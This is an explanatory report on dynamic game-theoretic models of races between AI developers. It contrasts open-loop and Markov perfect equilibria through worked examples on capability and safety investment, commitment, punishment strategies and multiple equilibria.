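# Open-loop and Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic models of AI races

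## What a dynamic model of an AI race contains

A dynamic model of an AI race describes mathematically how two or more developers (companies or states) build up AI capability over time when each cares how far its rivals have got. Economists and political scientists use such models to work out how fast the developers will go and how much effort they will put into safety.

How hard a model predicts two AI developers will race depends heavily on whether they commit to their investment in advance, an assumption that is easy to miss. If each developer commits at the start to a whole schedule of investment, the result is what economists call an open-loop equilibrium. If each can keep adjusting its investment to where both developers currently stand, the result is a Markov perfect equilibrium. Even if the two developers have identical goals, costs and technology, and nothing else about them changes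 between the versions, one version may predict a hard race and the other a mild one.

### Stocks, investment and payoffs

The two players are i and j. Each has a capability stock K, which is everything it has accumulated that makes its AI more capable, such as chips, trained models and know-how. In many models each also has a safety stock S, the accumulated means of making AI safe. A subscript shows the owner, so Kᵢ belongs to player i. Together, Kᵢ, Kⱼ, Sᵢ and Sⱼ make up the state, the list of quantities that determines what can happen from now on.

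Players cannot pick their stocks directly. They pick rates of investment, xᵢ in capability and yᵢ in safety, and the stocks follow from an equation of motion:

dKᵢ/dt = xᵢ − δKᵢ

dSᵢ/dt = yᵢ − δSᵢ

The change in a stock equals investment minus depreciation, where δ is the fraction of the stock that wears out or becomes outdated each year. This fraction can differ between capability and safety. If a lab has a capability stock of 50, invests 10 a year and loses 10 percent of the stock a year, the stock is growing at a rate of 10 − 5 = 5 a year. Losses rise with the stock until, at 100, they equal investment and growth stops. From here on, "racing intensity" means the rate x, and this report gives y alongside it wherever the model includes safety.

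In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses depreciation of 7 to 12 percent a year for ordinary physical capital and notes that data centres may lose value faster. Other modellers leave depreciation out. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each of two firms choose a speed between zero and one at every moment, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety in their model advances at a constant rate whatever the firms do. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) treats safety as a stock of knowledge that research adds to. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

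Then come the payoffs. At each moment a player earns a profit π that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and pays a cost C for what it invests. Money later counts for less than money now, at a discount rate r. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year, so a dollar ten years away counts as about 74 cents. Player i's total payoff adds all this up:

Vᵢ = ∫ e^(−rt) [π(Kᵢ, Kⱼ) − C(xᵢ) − C(yᵢ)] dt, from t = 0 onwards.

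If the race can end in disaster, the modeller adds a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the disaster occurs if it has not already, and weights payoffs at each future moment by the probability that no disaster has occurred by then. Even a small hazard adds up, and one percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of disaster over a year.

### Nash equilibrium

Each player's payoff depends on what the other does, so neither can find its best choice without considering the other's. The standard solution concept is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, in which no player would gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs.

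Suppose two labs each decide once, at the same moment, whether to go fast or slow. If both go slow, each gets 3. If both go fast, each gets 2. If only one goes fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Both going slow is not an equilibrium, because either lab could get 4 instead of 3 by switching to fast. Both going fast is an equilibrium, because a lab that slowed down alone would drop from 2 to 1. So the labs end up with 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both went slow. Now suppose going fast alone carries some risk of disaster, which lowers its payoff from 4 to 2.5. Both going fast is still an equilibrium, but both going slow is now one too, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one the labs will play.

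Gan's model has the same structure with more realistic quantities. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research. In equilibrium each chooses 50 percent, and the labs get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts in every field in 18 months. If a single share were chosen for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, it would be 0.06 percent, and the same progress would take 69 months. The 18 months is an input, since Gan tuned the model to produce that figure for racing labs. The finding is the gap between 18 and 69 months, and any error in the tuning affects it.

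### Paths and strategies

In the fast-or-slow example, what a lab decides and what it does are the same thing, but in a race that unfolds over time they differ. A path is what actually happens, such as how much a lab invests each year. A strategy is a plan for what the lab would do in every circumstance that could arise, including those that never do.

*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models an arms race between two states. In each period, they decide whether to build one more unit of arms, and then whether to attack. Arms accumulate without depreciating, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many units as the defender. With m = 2, both states build in the first two periods and then stop for good. Once each has two units, building one more would give a state a ratio of only 3 to 2, which is too low for an attack to succeed.

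This path alone does not explain why either state stops at two units. A state that built a third unit would be one step from a winning ratio of 4 to 2. The third unit would be a waste of money because the other state's strategy is to build in reply, though not with certainty. Suppose building costs a fifth of a state's income per period, each state values next period at 90 percent of this one, and conquest adds half the loser's income to the winner's. Under Fearon's formula, the lagging state then builds with a probability of about 96 percent. An observer would never see this reply, because both states stay at two units.

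If each state instead commits at the outset to build exactly twice, whatever the other does, the path is the same, but the strategies are no longer an equilibrium. Knowing that the other side will never respond, either state would do better to build two more units and attack. The restraint depended on the possibility of a reaction. In other races that possibility increases investment, so it is not safe to assume that it encourages restraint.

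Fudenberg and Koh define a strategy as assigning a speed to every date and every public history up to that date, while a Markov strategy depends only on the current state. They also point out that in continuous time, the same strategies can be consistent with more than one path. Suppose two firms race except when capability exactly equals safety, where they slow to the pace at which safety grows. When they reach that point, they may keep capability equal to safety or go straight past it. Both paths are consistent with the strategies because what a firm does at a single instant adds nothing to its capability, so the modeller has to add a rule about which paths count.

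### A race with one move

An early and still widely used model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is static. In it, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

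Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and one team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the probability of disaster rises by ε. In equilibrium the gain and loss balance, so se/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With two teams and μ and e both equal to 1, safety is one half and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams the risk is 80 percent. Letting the teams see one another's capabilities raises the two-team risk from 50 to 67 percent, a result Armstrong and colleagues found surprising.

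These are real insights about incentives, but teams in the model cannot respond to one another. Each team chooses its safety level s once, without seeing its rivals' choices, even when capabilities are public. Capability is drawn at random, so a team cannot build it up early to discourage the others, and it cannot hold back for a year to see whether they will too. Armstrong and colleagues describe a process in which each team cuts its safety a little in response to the others' cuts until they reach the equilibrium, but they do not formalize it. A footnote mentions that one could model it "rather than rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium".

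Later work has often kept the single move. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits, but left the rest of the race unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh also classify the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) as static. In that model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Gan's model is in between. Compute, capability and safety knowledge change from month to month, but each lab picks one constant research share for the whole period, so it does not react to those changes.

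There is some evidence that people act on the information a one-move model leaves out. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and those who were behind leaned more towards unsafe development. However, an experimental game is very different from a frontier lab.

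### Races without choices

Putting time into a model does not guarantee that anyone in it decides anything. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. In the notation used here, his arms race looks like this:

dKᵢ/dt = kKⱼ − aKᵢ + g

In Richardson's model, a state's stock of arms grows in proportion to its rival's stock (at rate k), shrinks in proportion to the burden of its own (at rate a, which Richardson called fatigue), and changes at a constant rate g because of standing grievances. If both states have a = 0.3, k = 0.1 and g = 10, each stock settles at 50. If k is 0.4 instead, both stocks grow without limit.

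In Richardson's equation, the formula kKⱼ + g replaces the player's choice xᵢ in the equation of motion above. Richardson's states react to each other, but they never consider whether reacting benefits them. Richardson knew this. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, recounts that he described the equations as what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

The distinction depends more on where the formula comes from than on how it looks. Smith notes that the political economist Michael Intriligator later derived equations of Richardson's type from states that optimise in a nuclear war. In that case k is a result and should change if weapons get cheaper or the stakes rise, whereas an assumed k stays fixed. Smith reports only limited evidence for stable equations of this kind in military spending, which gives little reason to trust a fixed k. India and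 Pakistan looked like one of the better cases from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship then seems to have broken down, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

Fixed rules remain common in recent work on AI. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which traces its approach to Richardson, the capabilities of attackers and defenders evolve while their actions stay constant. The most prominent example is Sytsma's RAND model, which describes two blocs competing over artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task a human can) but is not a game in the sense used here. Sytsma tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, deployment and hardware. Each gap changes at a rate that depends on the current gaps through constant coefficients, with a kink where hardware runs short. Savings rates are also constant,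 and Sytsma acknowledges in an appendix that this leaves out optimal choice. The model has no safety stock, because Sytsma assumes that the systems stay under control.

This design is reasonable for studying whether an early lead reinforces itself or fades. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with coefficients drawn from wide ranges, and in about half of them the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The design is less suited to evaluating policy. Sytsma models denying the leader chips and infrastructure as a shift in the coefficients that takes effect once the leader is five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, this denial prevents the hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases where technology does not reinforce its own growth (only about 80 runs) and in 6 percent of the cases where it does. A leader that expected the denial could stockpile chips beforehand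 or keep its lead just under fivefold. The equations allow neither, so both percentages assume a leader that does not anticipate the denial.

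## Open-loop equilibrium, in which developers commit to whole investment paths

An open-loop equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each developer chooses its entire investment path at the start. The path is a schedule xᵢ(t) that gives developer i's rate of investment at every future date. The schedule can depend on the date and on the initial stocks, but not on anything that happens later. Two schedules form an open-loop equilibrium if neither developer could raise its total payoff Vᵢ by switching to another schedule while its rival's schedule stays fixed.

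In *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, Steg (2024) compares open-loop equilibrium to Cournot competition, the textbook model in which each firm decides once how much to produce. The only difference is that in an open-loop model each firm chooses a whole investment path instead of a single quantity. So although the stocks change from year to year, each developer decides only once, as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race do.

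### What makes a path optimal

If player i takes its rival's path as given, it knows the rival's capability Kⱼ at every date. From its point of view, Kⱼ is like the weather forecast, something to plan around but not to influence. What remains is an ordinary problem of investing well over time, and the best path satisfies two conditions:

C′(xᵢ) = λᵢ

dλᵢ/dt = (r + δ)λᵢ − ∂π/∂Kᵢ

Here λᵢ is the shadow value of capability, the amount by which player i's payoff from now on would rise if its stock were one unit larger. C′(xᵢ) is the marginal cost of investment, the cost of one more unit at the current rate. Under the first condition, a developer should raise its investment until the next unit costs as much as it is worth.

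The second condition governs how that worth changes. Holding a unit of capability for a year forgoes interest (rλᵢ) and loses part of the unit to wear (δλᵢ). On an optimal path, these losses equal the extra profit the unit brings in, ∂π/∂Kᵢ, plus any gain in its value. The same two conditions appear in *Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 1987), which models two countries accumulating weapons and describes interest plus depreciation minus any gain in value as the "user cost" of a weapon. The model also requires the discounted value of the stock to shrink to zero in the distant future, so that no country keeps piling up weapons whose benefit never arrives. If profits depend on safety too, a second pair of conditions with the same form governs investment in the safety stock.

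Suppose that profit, in billions of dollars a year, is 0.6Kᵢ − 0.001Kᵢ² − 0.001KᵢKⱼ, and that investing at rate xᵢ costs xᵢ²/10. The discount rate is 5 percent and depreciation is 10 percent. If both developers have a stock of 100, one more unit brings either of them 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 a year. The shadow value is then constant at 0.3/0.15 = 2, and the marginal cost xᵢ/5 equals 2 when xᵢ is 10. A stock of 100 also loses 10 units a year to depreciation, so this investment keeps it constant. If both developers start at 100, then both investing 10 a year forever is an open-loop equilibrium.

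These conditions do not include one for the value of the rival's capability to player i. An extra unit of Kⱼ lowers player i's profit, but player i cannot change Kⱼ, so the size of the harm does not affect how much it should invest.

### Unable to revise, or unable to see

A developer might keep to its schedule because it cannot change it, for example if it has signed ten years of contracts for chips and power with ruinous penalties for cancelling. Or it might be free to change the schedule at any time but have no idea how its rival is doing, because the rival works in secret. Chevalier-Roignant and Trigeorgis (2011), in *Preemptive Capacity Investment under Uncertainty*, mention that a firm's investment may ignore its rival's stock either because the firm can't observe what the rival is doing or because it chooses to commit in advance.

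The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the policy lessons differ. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw recommend that countries monitor each other's weapons, because monitoring leads to smaller stocks in their model. This makes sense if countries stick to their plans because they don't know each other's stocks, but better intelligence would change nothing if they were bound by contracts.

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw note that the open-loop solution stays the same if each developer can see its own stock but not its rival's. The model has no randomness, so a developer can work out its current stock from its initial stock and past investment. Chevalier-Roignant and Trigeorgis point out that a single decision maker in a world without uncertainty does equally well with a schedule fixed in advance or a rule based on the current stock, because both describe the same policy. A developer whose rival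 cannot see its stock is in the same position.

However, this equivalence holds only while everything goes to plan. A developer that can see its own stock would change its investment if half the stock disappeared.

### A fire in year two

Open-loop equilibrium plans are time consistent, which means that no developer wants to change its plan partway through if everyone has followed theirs so far. Suppose that the two developers in the example stop after two years to reconsider, with both stocks at 100, as expected. If either could now do better by changing the rest of its schedule while the other carries on, it could have included that change from the start and earned more overall. Its original schedule would then not have been a best reply. In equilibrium both schedules are best replies, so neither developer wants to change anything.

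Open-loop equilibrium covers only the situations that the developers' plans bring about. Suppose instead that in year two a fire destroys 80 percent of the rival's capability, mostly data centres, cutting its stock from 100 to 20. Under the original schedules, both developers continue to invest 10 a year.

For the developer that escaped the fire, an extra unit of capability now brings in 0.38 a year instead of 0.3, because there is less competition. The additional 0.08 fades by 10 percent a year as the rival's stock recovers. In total, an extra unit is worth 2.32 but still costs only 2 at the old rate of investment, so the developer should invest more. The rival has an even stronger reason to invest more, because its own stock is so low that an extra unit is worth 2.64 to it. With a different profit function, the fire could be a reason to cut back. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's arms race,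 for instance, an extra weapon is worth less when the other side has fewer. In either case, the old schedule would still be the best one only by coincidence.

For this reason, open-loop equilibria are usually not subgame perfect. Subgame perfection requires each player's strategy to be a best reply after every history, including unexpected ones. For their model, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw require the rest of the solution to be a Nash equilibrium from any date onwards, whatever weapon stocks the two countries have at that date. The schedules of 10 a year are still a Nash equilibrium when the stocks are 100 and 100, but not when they are 100 and 20.

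In an open-loop equilibrium, developers do not respond to a rival's deliberate moves, just as they do not respond to a fire that the model says cannot happen. Suppose one developer considers doubling its investment for two years to get ahead. It assumes that the other will not respond, however large its lead becomes. If the other would in fact respond, by cutting back or by increasing its own investment, the first developer has misjudged the value of the extra investment and may have chosen the wrong path from the beginning. Steg makes this objection to open-loop models of investment, where firms have to follow their initial plans even when the plans are no longer optimal, and argues that their failure to react is not credible.

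The objection is much weaker if the developers can't see each other. A developer that has not heard about the fire has no reason to change its plan to invest 10 a year. An open-loop model is therefore easier to defend for a race between secret programmes than for one in which each side can watch the other build data centres.

### Committing together and moving first

The word "commitment" causes some confusion here because it also describes a move meant to influence other players. In an open-loop equilibrium, both developers commit simultaneously, so neither commitment can affect the other. If one developer instead moves first, its rival sees the commitment before deciding how to respond.

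When going fast alone paid 2.5, the earlier fast-or-slow game had two equilibria, one with both labs going slow and one with both going fast. If one lab chooses first and commits to going slow, the other gets 3 by going slow and only 2.5 by going fast, so it goes slow and the labs avoid the worse equilibrium. In the original version, where going fast alone paid 4, the same commitment would be a mistake, because the other lab would go fast and leave the first with a payoff of 1.

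Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn give a richer example, a static model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Investment in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while investment in safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to bring doom when it arrives.

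Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firm that does it only if there are fewer firms than this. In larger markets the expected payoff is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three authors work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so while others are racing it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical size, firms put enough of them into safety to lower the risk of doom, but above it the risk rises.

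In this model, if one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. This first-mover advantage depends on the rivals seeing the commitment before they choose. In an open-loop equilibrium, all firms choose their schedules at the same time, so one firm's choice of an equally cautious schedule would not slow the others.

Whether a firm can credibly promise to go slow depends on the race. In some races, going slow is a firm's best choice once its rivals have slowed down, so it has little reason to break the promise. In others, the firm would gain by breaking it as soon as its rivals had slowed. A static model cannot show whether the firm would do so, because the model has no later date at which the firm could speed up again.

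### Why modellers use it

Open-loop equilibria are common despite their awkward assumption, mostly because they are much easier to calculate. With two players and one stock each, the modeller has to solve four ordinary differential equations, one for each stock and one for each shadow value, and time is the only independent variable. If the players can react, the modeller has to work out what every possible combination of stocks is worth to each player, including combinations that never occur. This requires solving a pair of linked partial differential equations, which van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw say usually have no exact solution. They get one by assuming that payoffs are quadratic.

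The economist Dagobert Brito introduced this approach to the study of arms races in *A Dynamic Model of an Armaments Race* (1972). In Richardson's earlier model, states followed a fixed formula. Brito gave them objectives and turned the race into a differential game, in which the players' choices drive stocks that change continuously. According to van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, he considered only strategies that the countries commit to in advance.

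They also found that in their open-loop equilibrium, each country's investment at every date equals a constant plus a multiple of the gap between the other side's stock and its own. This looks just like one of Richardson's equations, although neither country is reacting to anything and both are carrying out their schedules. So if a country's military spending rises and falls with its rival's arsenal, that alone does not prove that it is responding to the rival.

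Research on competition between firms changed in a similar way a decade later. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, combined two earlier approaches to innovation races. Game theorists had studied rival firms that each pick a single level of research spending. Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz had let a firm vary its spending over time, but treated this as one firm's decision problem rather than as a game. In Reinganum's model, several firms accumulate knowledge, each new unit of knowledge is equally likely to bring success, and costs rise with the square of the speed of research. In equilibrium, every firm keeps speeding up its research until one succeeds or they all give up at a set date.

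Fudenberg and Koh credit Reinganum's paper with introducing commitment to open-loop strategies that vary over time. This slightly simplifies her model, in which firms are free to respond to one another's knowledge but have no reason to in equilibrium. She warns that this result will not carry over to other assumptions about the odds of success. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* counts her model as an exception, since most models in the field had firms commit to their research spending in advance.

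Doubts about the assumption are almost as old as its use. Steg traces them to 1979, when the economist Michael Spence questioned whether firms accumulating capital could plausibly commit to their plans. Yet Steg lists models of gradual investment under uncertainty that still used open-loop strategies 40 years later. These strategies are convenient because each firm can ignore all future investment, including its own, and only has to decide whether now is the best time to add one more unit.

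## Markov perfect equilibrium, in which developers react to the current state

A developer that can observe its rival and revise its plans needs a rule for investing rather than a fixed schedule. A Markov strategy is a rule of the form xᵢ = φᵢ(Kᵢ, Kⱼ), in which the rate of investment depends on the current stocks but not on their history. If the model includes safety stocks, the rule can depend on those as well.

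Two Markov strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium, also called a feedback equilibrium, if each is a best reply to the other from every state, including states that the players never reach. *What Does a Dynamic Oligopoly Maximize?* (Rincón-Zapatero, 2024) defines it as an equilibrium in which no player can do better by switching to another strategy, whatever the date and stocks at which the game starts. The open-loop schedules of 10 a year don't meet this condition, as the fire example showed.

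Fudenberg and Koh prove that in their model, if a developer's rival follows a Markov rule, the developer has a Markov rule that does at least as well as any strategy that also depends on past actions. The rival responds only to the current stocks, so once the developer knows them, the past does not help it predict what the rival will do.

### What a state is worth

To find a best reply, a developer has to know what each combination of stocks is worth to it. Let Vᵢ(Kᵢ, Kⱼ) now stand for the highest total payoff that player i can get from those stocks onwards while its rival follows the rule φⱼ. Leaving safety aside, this value satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

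rVᵢ = max over xᵢ of { π(Kᵢ, Kⱼ) − C(xᵢ) + (∂Vᵢ/∂Kᵢ)(xᵢ − δKᵢ) + (∂Vᵢ/∂Kⱼ)(φⱼ(Kᵢ, Kⱼ) − δKⱼ) }

The developer's position can be thought of as an asset. The left side of the equation, rVᵢ, is a year's interest on the asset's value, and the right side is what the asset yields in a year. Part of the yield is cash, the profit π minus the cost of investment C. The rest is the change in the asset's value as the stocks change. Player i's own stock grows at the rate xᵢ − δKᵢ, and each extra unit is worth ∂Vᵢ/∂Kᵢ. The rival's stock grows at the rate φⱼ − δKⱼ, and each extra unit changes player i's value by ∂Vᵢ/∂Kⱼ, which is negative if a stronger rival makes player i worse off.

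Player i picks the xᵢ that maximizes the right side. Its choice affects only the cost and the growth of its own stock, so the best rate satisfies C′(xᵢ) = ∂Vᵢ/∂Kᵢ. This condition has the same form as the open-loop one, with ∂Vᵢ/∂Kᵢ in place of the shadow value λᵢ, but the value of an extra unit of stock now includes the effect of the rival's response, because the rival's rule φⱼ depends on Kᵢ. The rival's equation likewise contains φᵢ, so an equilibrium has to solve both equations together at every combination of stocks.

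### The fire again

For the two developers with the burnt data centres, one solution is a rule that both follow:

xᵢ = 15.15 − 0.0335Kᵢ − 0.0158Kⱼ

A developer invests less when its own stock is large, and somewhat less when its rival's stock is large. If nothing disturbs the race, both stocks settle at about 101.5, slightly above the open-loop level of 100.

After the fire, which leaves stocks of 100 and 20, the developer that escaped raises its investment from 10 a year to 11.5, and the one that lost its data centres raises its investment from 10 to 12.9. Ten years later, the damaged developer has rebuilt its stock to about 80, compared with 71 if it had kept to its old schedule.

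The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation also gives the value of the fire to the developer that escaped it. In billions of dollars a year, that developer earns a profit of 48 and spends 13.2 on investment. Its own stock is growing by 1.5 units a year, each worth 2.30, which adds 3.4. Its rival's stock is growing by 10.9 units a year, each reducing the value of its position by 0.56, which subtracts 6.1. The total, 32.1, equals the 5 percent discount rate times the value of its position, so the position is worth 642 billion. This is 44 billion more than the 598 billion it was worth with both stocks at 100.

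A developer responds to a change in its rival's units in the same way whether the change was accidental or deliberate. If one developer doubled its investment for two years, it would end up with about 18 extra units, and its rival would then invest about 0.3 a year less. In this example the reaction is too weak to change the outcome much, but that depends on the numbers in the profit function, so the closeness of 100 and 101.5 is not a general result.

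### Which facts belong in the state

For a long time, modellers decided case by case what players could react to. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, proposed a general rule that strategies should depend only on payoff-relevant history. Two histories count as the same state if a player would rank its future options the same way after either one, provided the other players also treat the two alike. The state is the coarsest grouping of histories that satisfies this condition. A lab with a stock of 100 faces the same future whether it built the stock steadily or in one burst, so the state leaves out how the stock was built. It also leaves out a broken promise, unless the breach has a lasting material effect, such as a fine that the lab still has to pay.

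They defend this restriction partly on practical grounds. Restricting strategies this way often reduces the number of equilibria, which makes the model's predictions more specific, and it lets a researcher isolate the effect of the stocks. It also leaves fewer parameters to estimate.

They also defend it on principle. Markov strategies are the simplest ones consistent with rationality, because no player conditions on a variable merely because the others do. Two labs that raced every leap year, each only because it expected the other to, would be conditioning on such a variable. Under the restriction, players behave identically in strategically identical situations, regardless of how they got there. The restriction also fits the idea that minor causes should have minor effects, so an event that changes nobody's options should not change anybody's behaviour.

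Maskin and Tirole quote an objection from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose a bargainer's strategy is always to demand 50 percent, but the bargainer has demanded 60 percent for 17 rounds in a row. If the other side still believes in the strategy, it must expect a demand of 50 percent in round 18. Assuming simple strategies therefore means also assuming something much less natural, that the opponent never learns. Maskin and Tirole answer that Rubinstein is really describing players who are unsure of each other's preferences. For such games they instead recommend Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players update their beliefs as they watch each other.

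This answer is sound, but it makes the concept harder to apply. AI developers do not know how much their rivals care about winning or avoiding disaster. A lab that has invested 15 a year for three years, when everyone expected 10, has revealed something about its goals. To let a rival learn from this, a modeller has to add the rival's beliefs to the state, alongside the stocks.

### Cooperation and punishment

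The terminology is inconsistent. Dockner and Long (1991), in *International Pollution Control*, note that the older literature on differential games calls Markov strategies feedback or closed-loop strategies. Horniaček, in *Continuous Strategy Markov Equilibrium in a Dynamic Duopoly with Capacity Constraints*, treats a Markov strategy as a special case of a closed-loop strategy. This wider use of "closed-loop" is more helpful, because a player that observes the race can also remember its earlier states.

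Suppose a rival's strategy is to invest 10 a year until someone invests more, and then 15 a year forever. If a lab invests 14 for a year and then lets its stock wear down to where it was, the rival keeps punishing it by investing 15. A rival with a Markov strategy would return to what it was doing before. Subgame perfection permits both kinds of strategy, so long as they are best replies after every history. Every Markov perfect equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect, but many subgame perfect equilibria are not Markov. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris observe that in repeated games, punishments that depend on payoff-irrelevant history greatly enlarge the set of equilibria.

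In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) criticise the use of Markov perfect equilibrium in Fearon's arms race model because players restricted to Markov strategies cannot cooperate by threatening to punish. They consider the approach useful for studying incentives but think it leaves out self-enforcing agreements, which they regard as essential in past competitions. The paper is a preliminary draft, and no journal version seems to have followed.

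In their own model of such an agreement, two states can do research that yields discoveries at random, and one starts ahead by a gap G. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, which keeps the gap at G. In return, the laggard does no research. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without doing research, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and there are fewer accidents because only one side experiments. If the leader ever withholds knowledge it owes, or the laggard does any research, they revert permanently to a non-cooperative equilibrium, which may be an all-out race.

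The objection is right that Markov strategies don't remember past actions, but they can still punish a deviation that changes a stock, because they can respond to the stock. In Fearon's model, for example, both states stop at two units of arms because a third would very probably make the other side build too. That threat depends only on the current arsenals.

Part of Stafford and Trager's deal could work the same way. If the leader withholds knowledge, the gap widens to G + 1, and a Markov laggard could start researching in response. If the laggard cheats and discovers something, the gap narrows. But if it cheats and discovers nothing, the stocks stay the same, and a Markov leader has nothing to react to. The punishment would also have to stop whenever the gap returned to G. Whether these weaker threats could sustain the deal would depend on the payoffs.

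In Horniaček's model, two firms choose both their prices and their investment in capacity, but their strategies depend only on current capacities. Undercutting a rival on price doesn't change capacities, so the rival cannot punish it, and prices end up at their ordinary competitive level for the given capacities. But if a firm builds too much capacity, its rival can respond. When the firms are patient enough, such responses support equilibria in which capacities converge to a level where neither firm could gain without the other losing.

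These punishments are cruder than those available to players who remember past moves. A firm cannot count how many rounds a punishment has lasted, and it cannot tell from the capacities alone who deviated, so both firms have to go through the same punishment path. For AI developers, skipping a promised safety test might be the equivalent of a price cut. If the test would not have changed either lab's stocks, a rival with a Markov strategy cannot penalise the lab for skipping it, though it can respond to an unexpectedly large data centre.

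### Many equilibria in one game

The rule in the fire example is linear, so each extra unit of stock changes investment by the same amount. Modellers like linear rules because they can calculate them, but a game may have other equilibria. Tsutsui and Mino (1990) studied two firms competing in a market with sticky prices and also found non-linear Markov strategies. Dockner and Long then applied Tsutsui and Mino's method to pollution.

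In Dockner and Long's game, two countries add to a shared stock of pollution P. A country that emits at rate E gains AE − E²/2 from the goods it produces and loses sP²/2 from the pollution, and the stock decays at rate δ. If both countries follow the same rule E(P), the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation reduces to a condition on its slope:

E′(P) = [(r + δ)(E − A) + sP] / (3E − A − δP)

This ties the slope of the rule at each pollution level to the emissions there but does not fix those emissions, so a modeller can start from many different values and trace out a different curve from each. Many curves are possible because how much a country wants to emit depends on how it expects its neighbour to respond to higher pollution, and more than one set of expectations can turn out to be correct.

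With A = 10, δ = 1, s = 1 and a discount rate close to zero, the long-run pollution stock is 20 if countries ignore pollution entirely, 4 if they cooperate fully, and 8 in the linear equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each country emits a third of a unit less for every extra unit in the stock, so each knows that its neighbour will offset part of any extra pollution it causes. But Dockner and Long's non-linear equilibria can support any long-run stock between 4 and 20. In those with a stock near 4, each country emits almost half a unit more for every extra unit in the stock. Each then has a reason to limit its emissions, because polluting more would lead its neighbour to pollute more too.

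Dockner and Long stress that this requires no trigger strategies or other retaliation, but it does require patience. At a discount rate of 0.1, the lowest stock their equilibria can support is about 4.6, compared with 4.3 under full cooperation.

These non-linear rules cover only some levels of pollution. If a country can push the stock outside that range, the rules don't specify how its neighbour would respond there, so we can't tell whether the country would gain by doing so. Rowat (2006), in *Non-linear strategies in a linear quadratic differential game*, avoided restricting the state space to suit each solution. Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, find that in their version of the game, only the linear rule is both continuous and valid at every stock level.

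Near-cooperative equilibria are possible again if the modeller allows rules with jumps. Jaakkola and Wagener construct all the symmetric equilibria with finitely many jumps for a climate game with five identical major powers. In one of them, the powers emit heavily until the carbon stock reaches 0.6 trillion tonnes, then abruptly cut emissions to a level that keeps it there. If the stock rises any further, all five start emitting more, and at 0.65 trillion tonnes their emissions jump, sending the stock towards 3.7 trillion. Each power holds back at 0.6 trillion to avoid triggering this. The powers don't need to remember who emitted what, because the punishment is part of the rule for higher stocks.

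How well the players do depends heavily on which equilibrium they settle on. The linear equilibrium achieves a little over half of the gain that full cooperation would bring relative to ignoring the damage altogether, while the best equilibrium for a given starting stock achieves between 80 and 100 percent. Some equilibria are worse than the linear one, but only at high carbon stocks. In those equilibria, every country emits heavily because the others do, and no single country can bring the stock back down.

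These percentages do not carry over to AI. The climate game has one stock, which harms everyone, whereas even a simple AI race has a capability stock for each developer. Jaakkola and Wagener leave games with several stocks to future work. They also acknowledge that their equilibria are not always renegotiation-proof. If the five powers could renegotiate once the stock had passed 0.6, they might well prefer a new agreement to letting the stock rise towards 3.7, and a power that expected this would have less to fear from overshooting.

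Still, the results weaken one of Maskin and Tirole's practical arguments, because the Markov restriction leaves a huge number of equilibria here. They also complicate comparisons with open-loop equilibrium. A modeller who reports a single Markov perfect equilibrium has often picked the linear one for convenience, and in the climate game that equilibrium is among the least cooperative.

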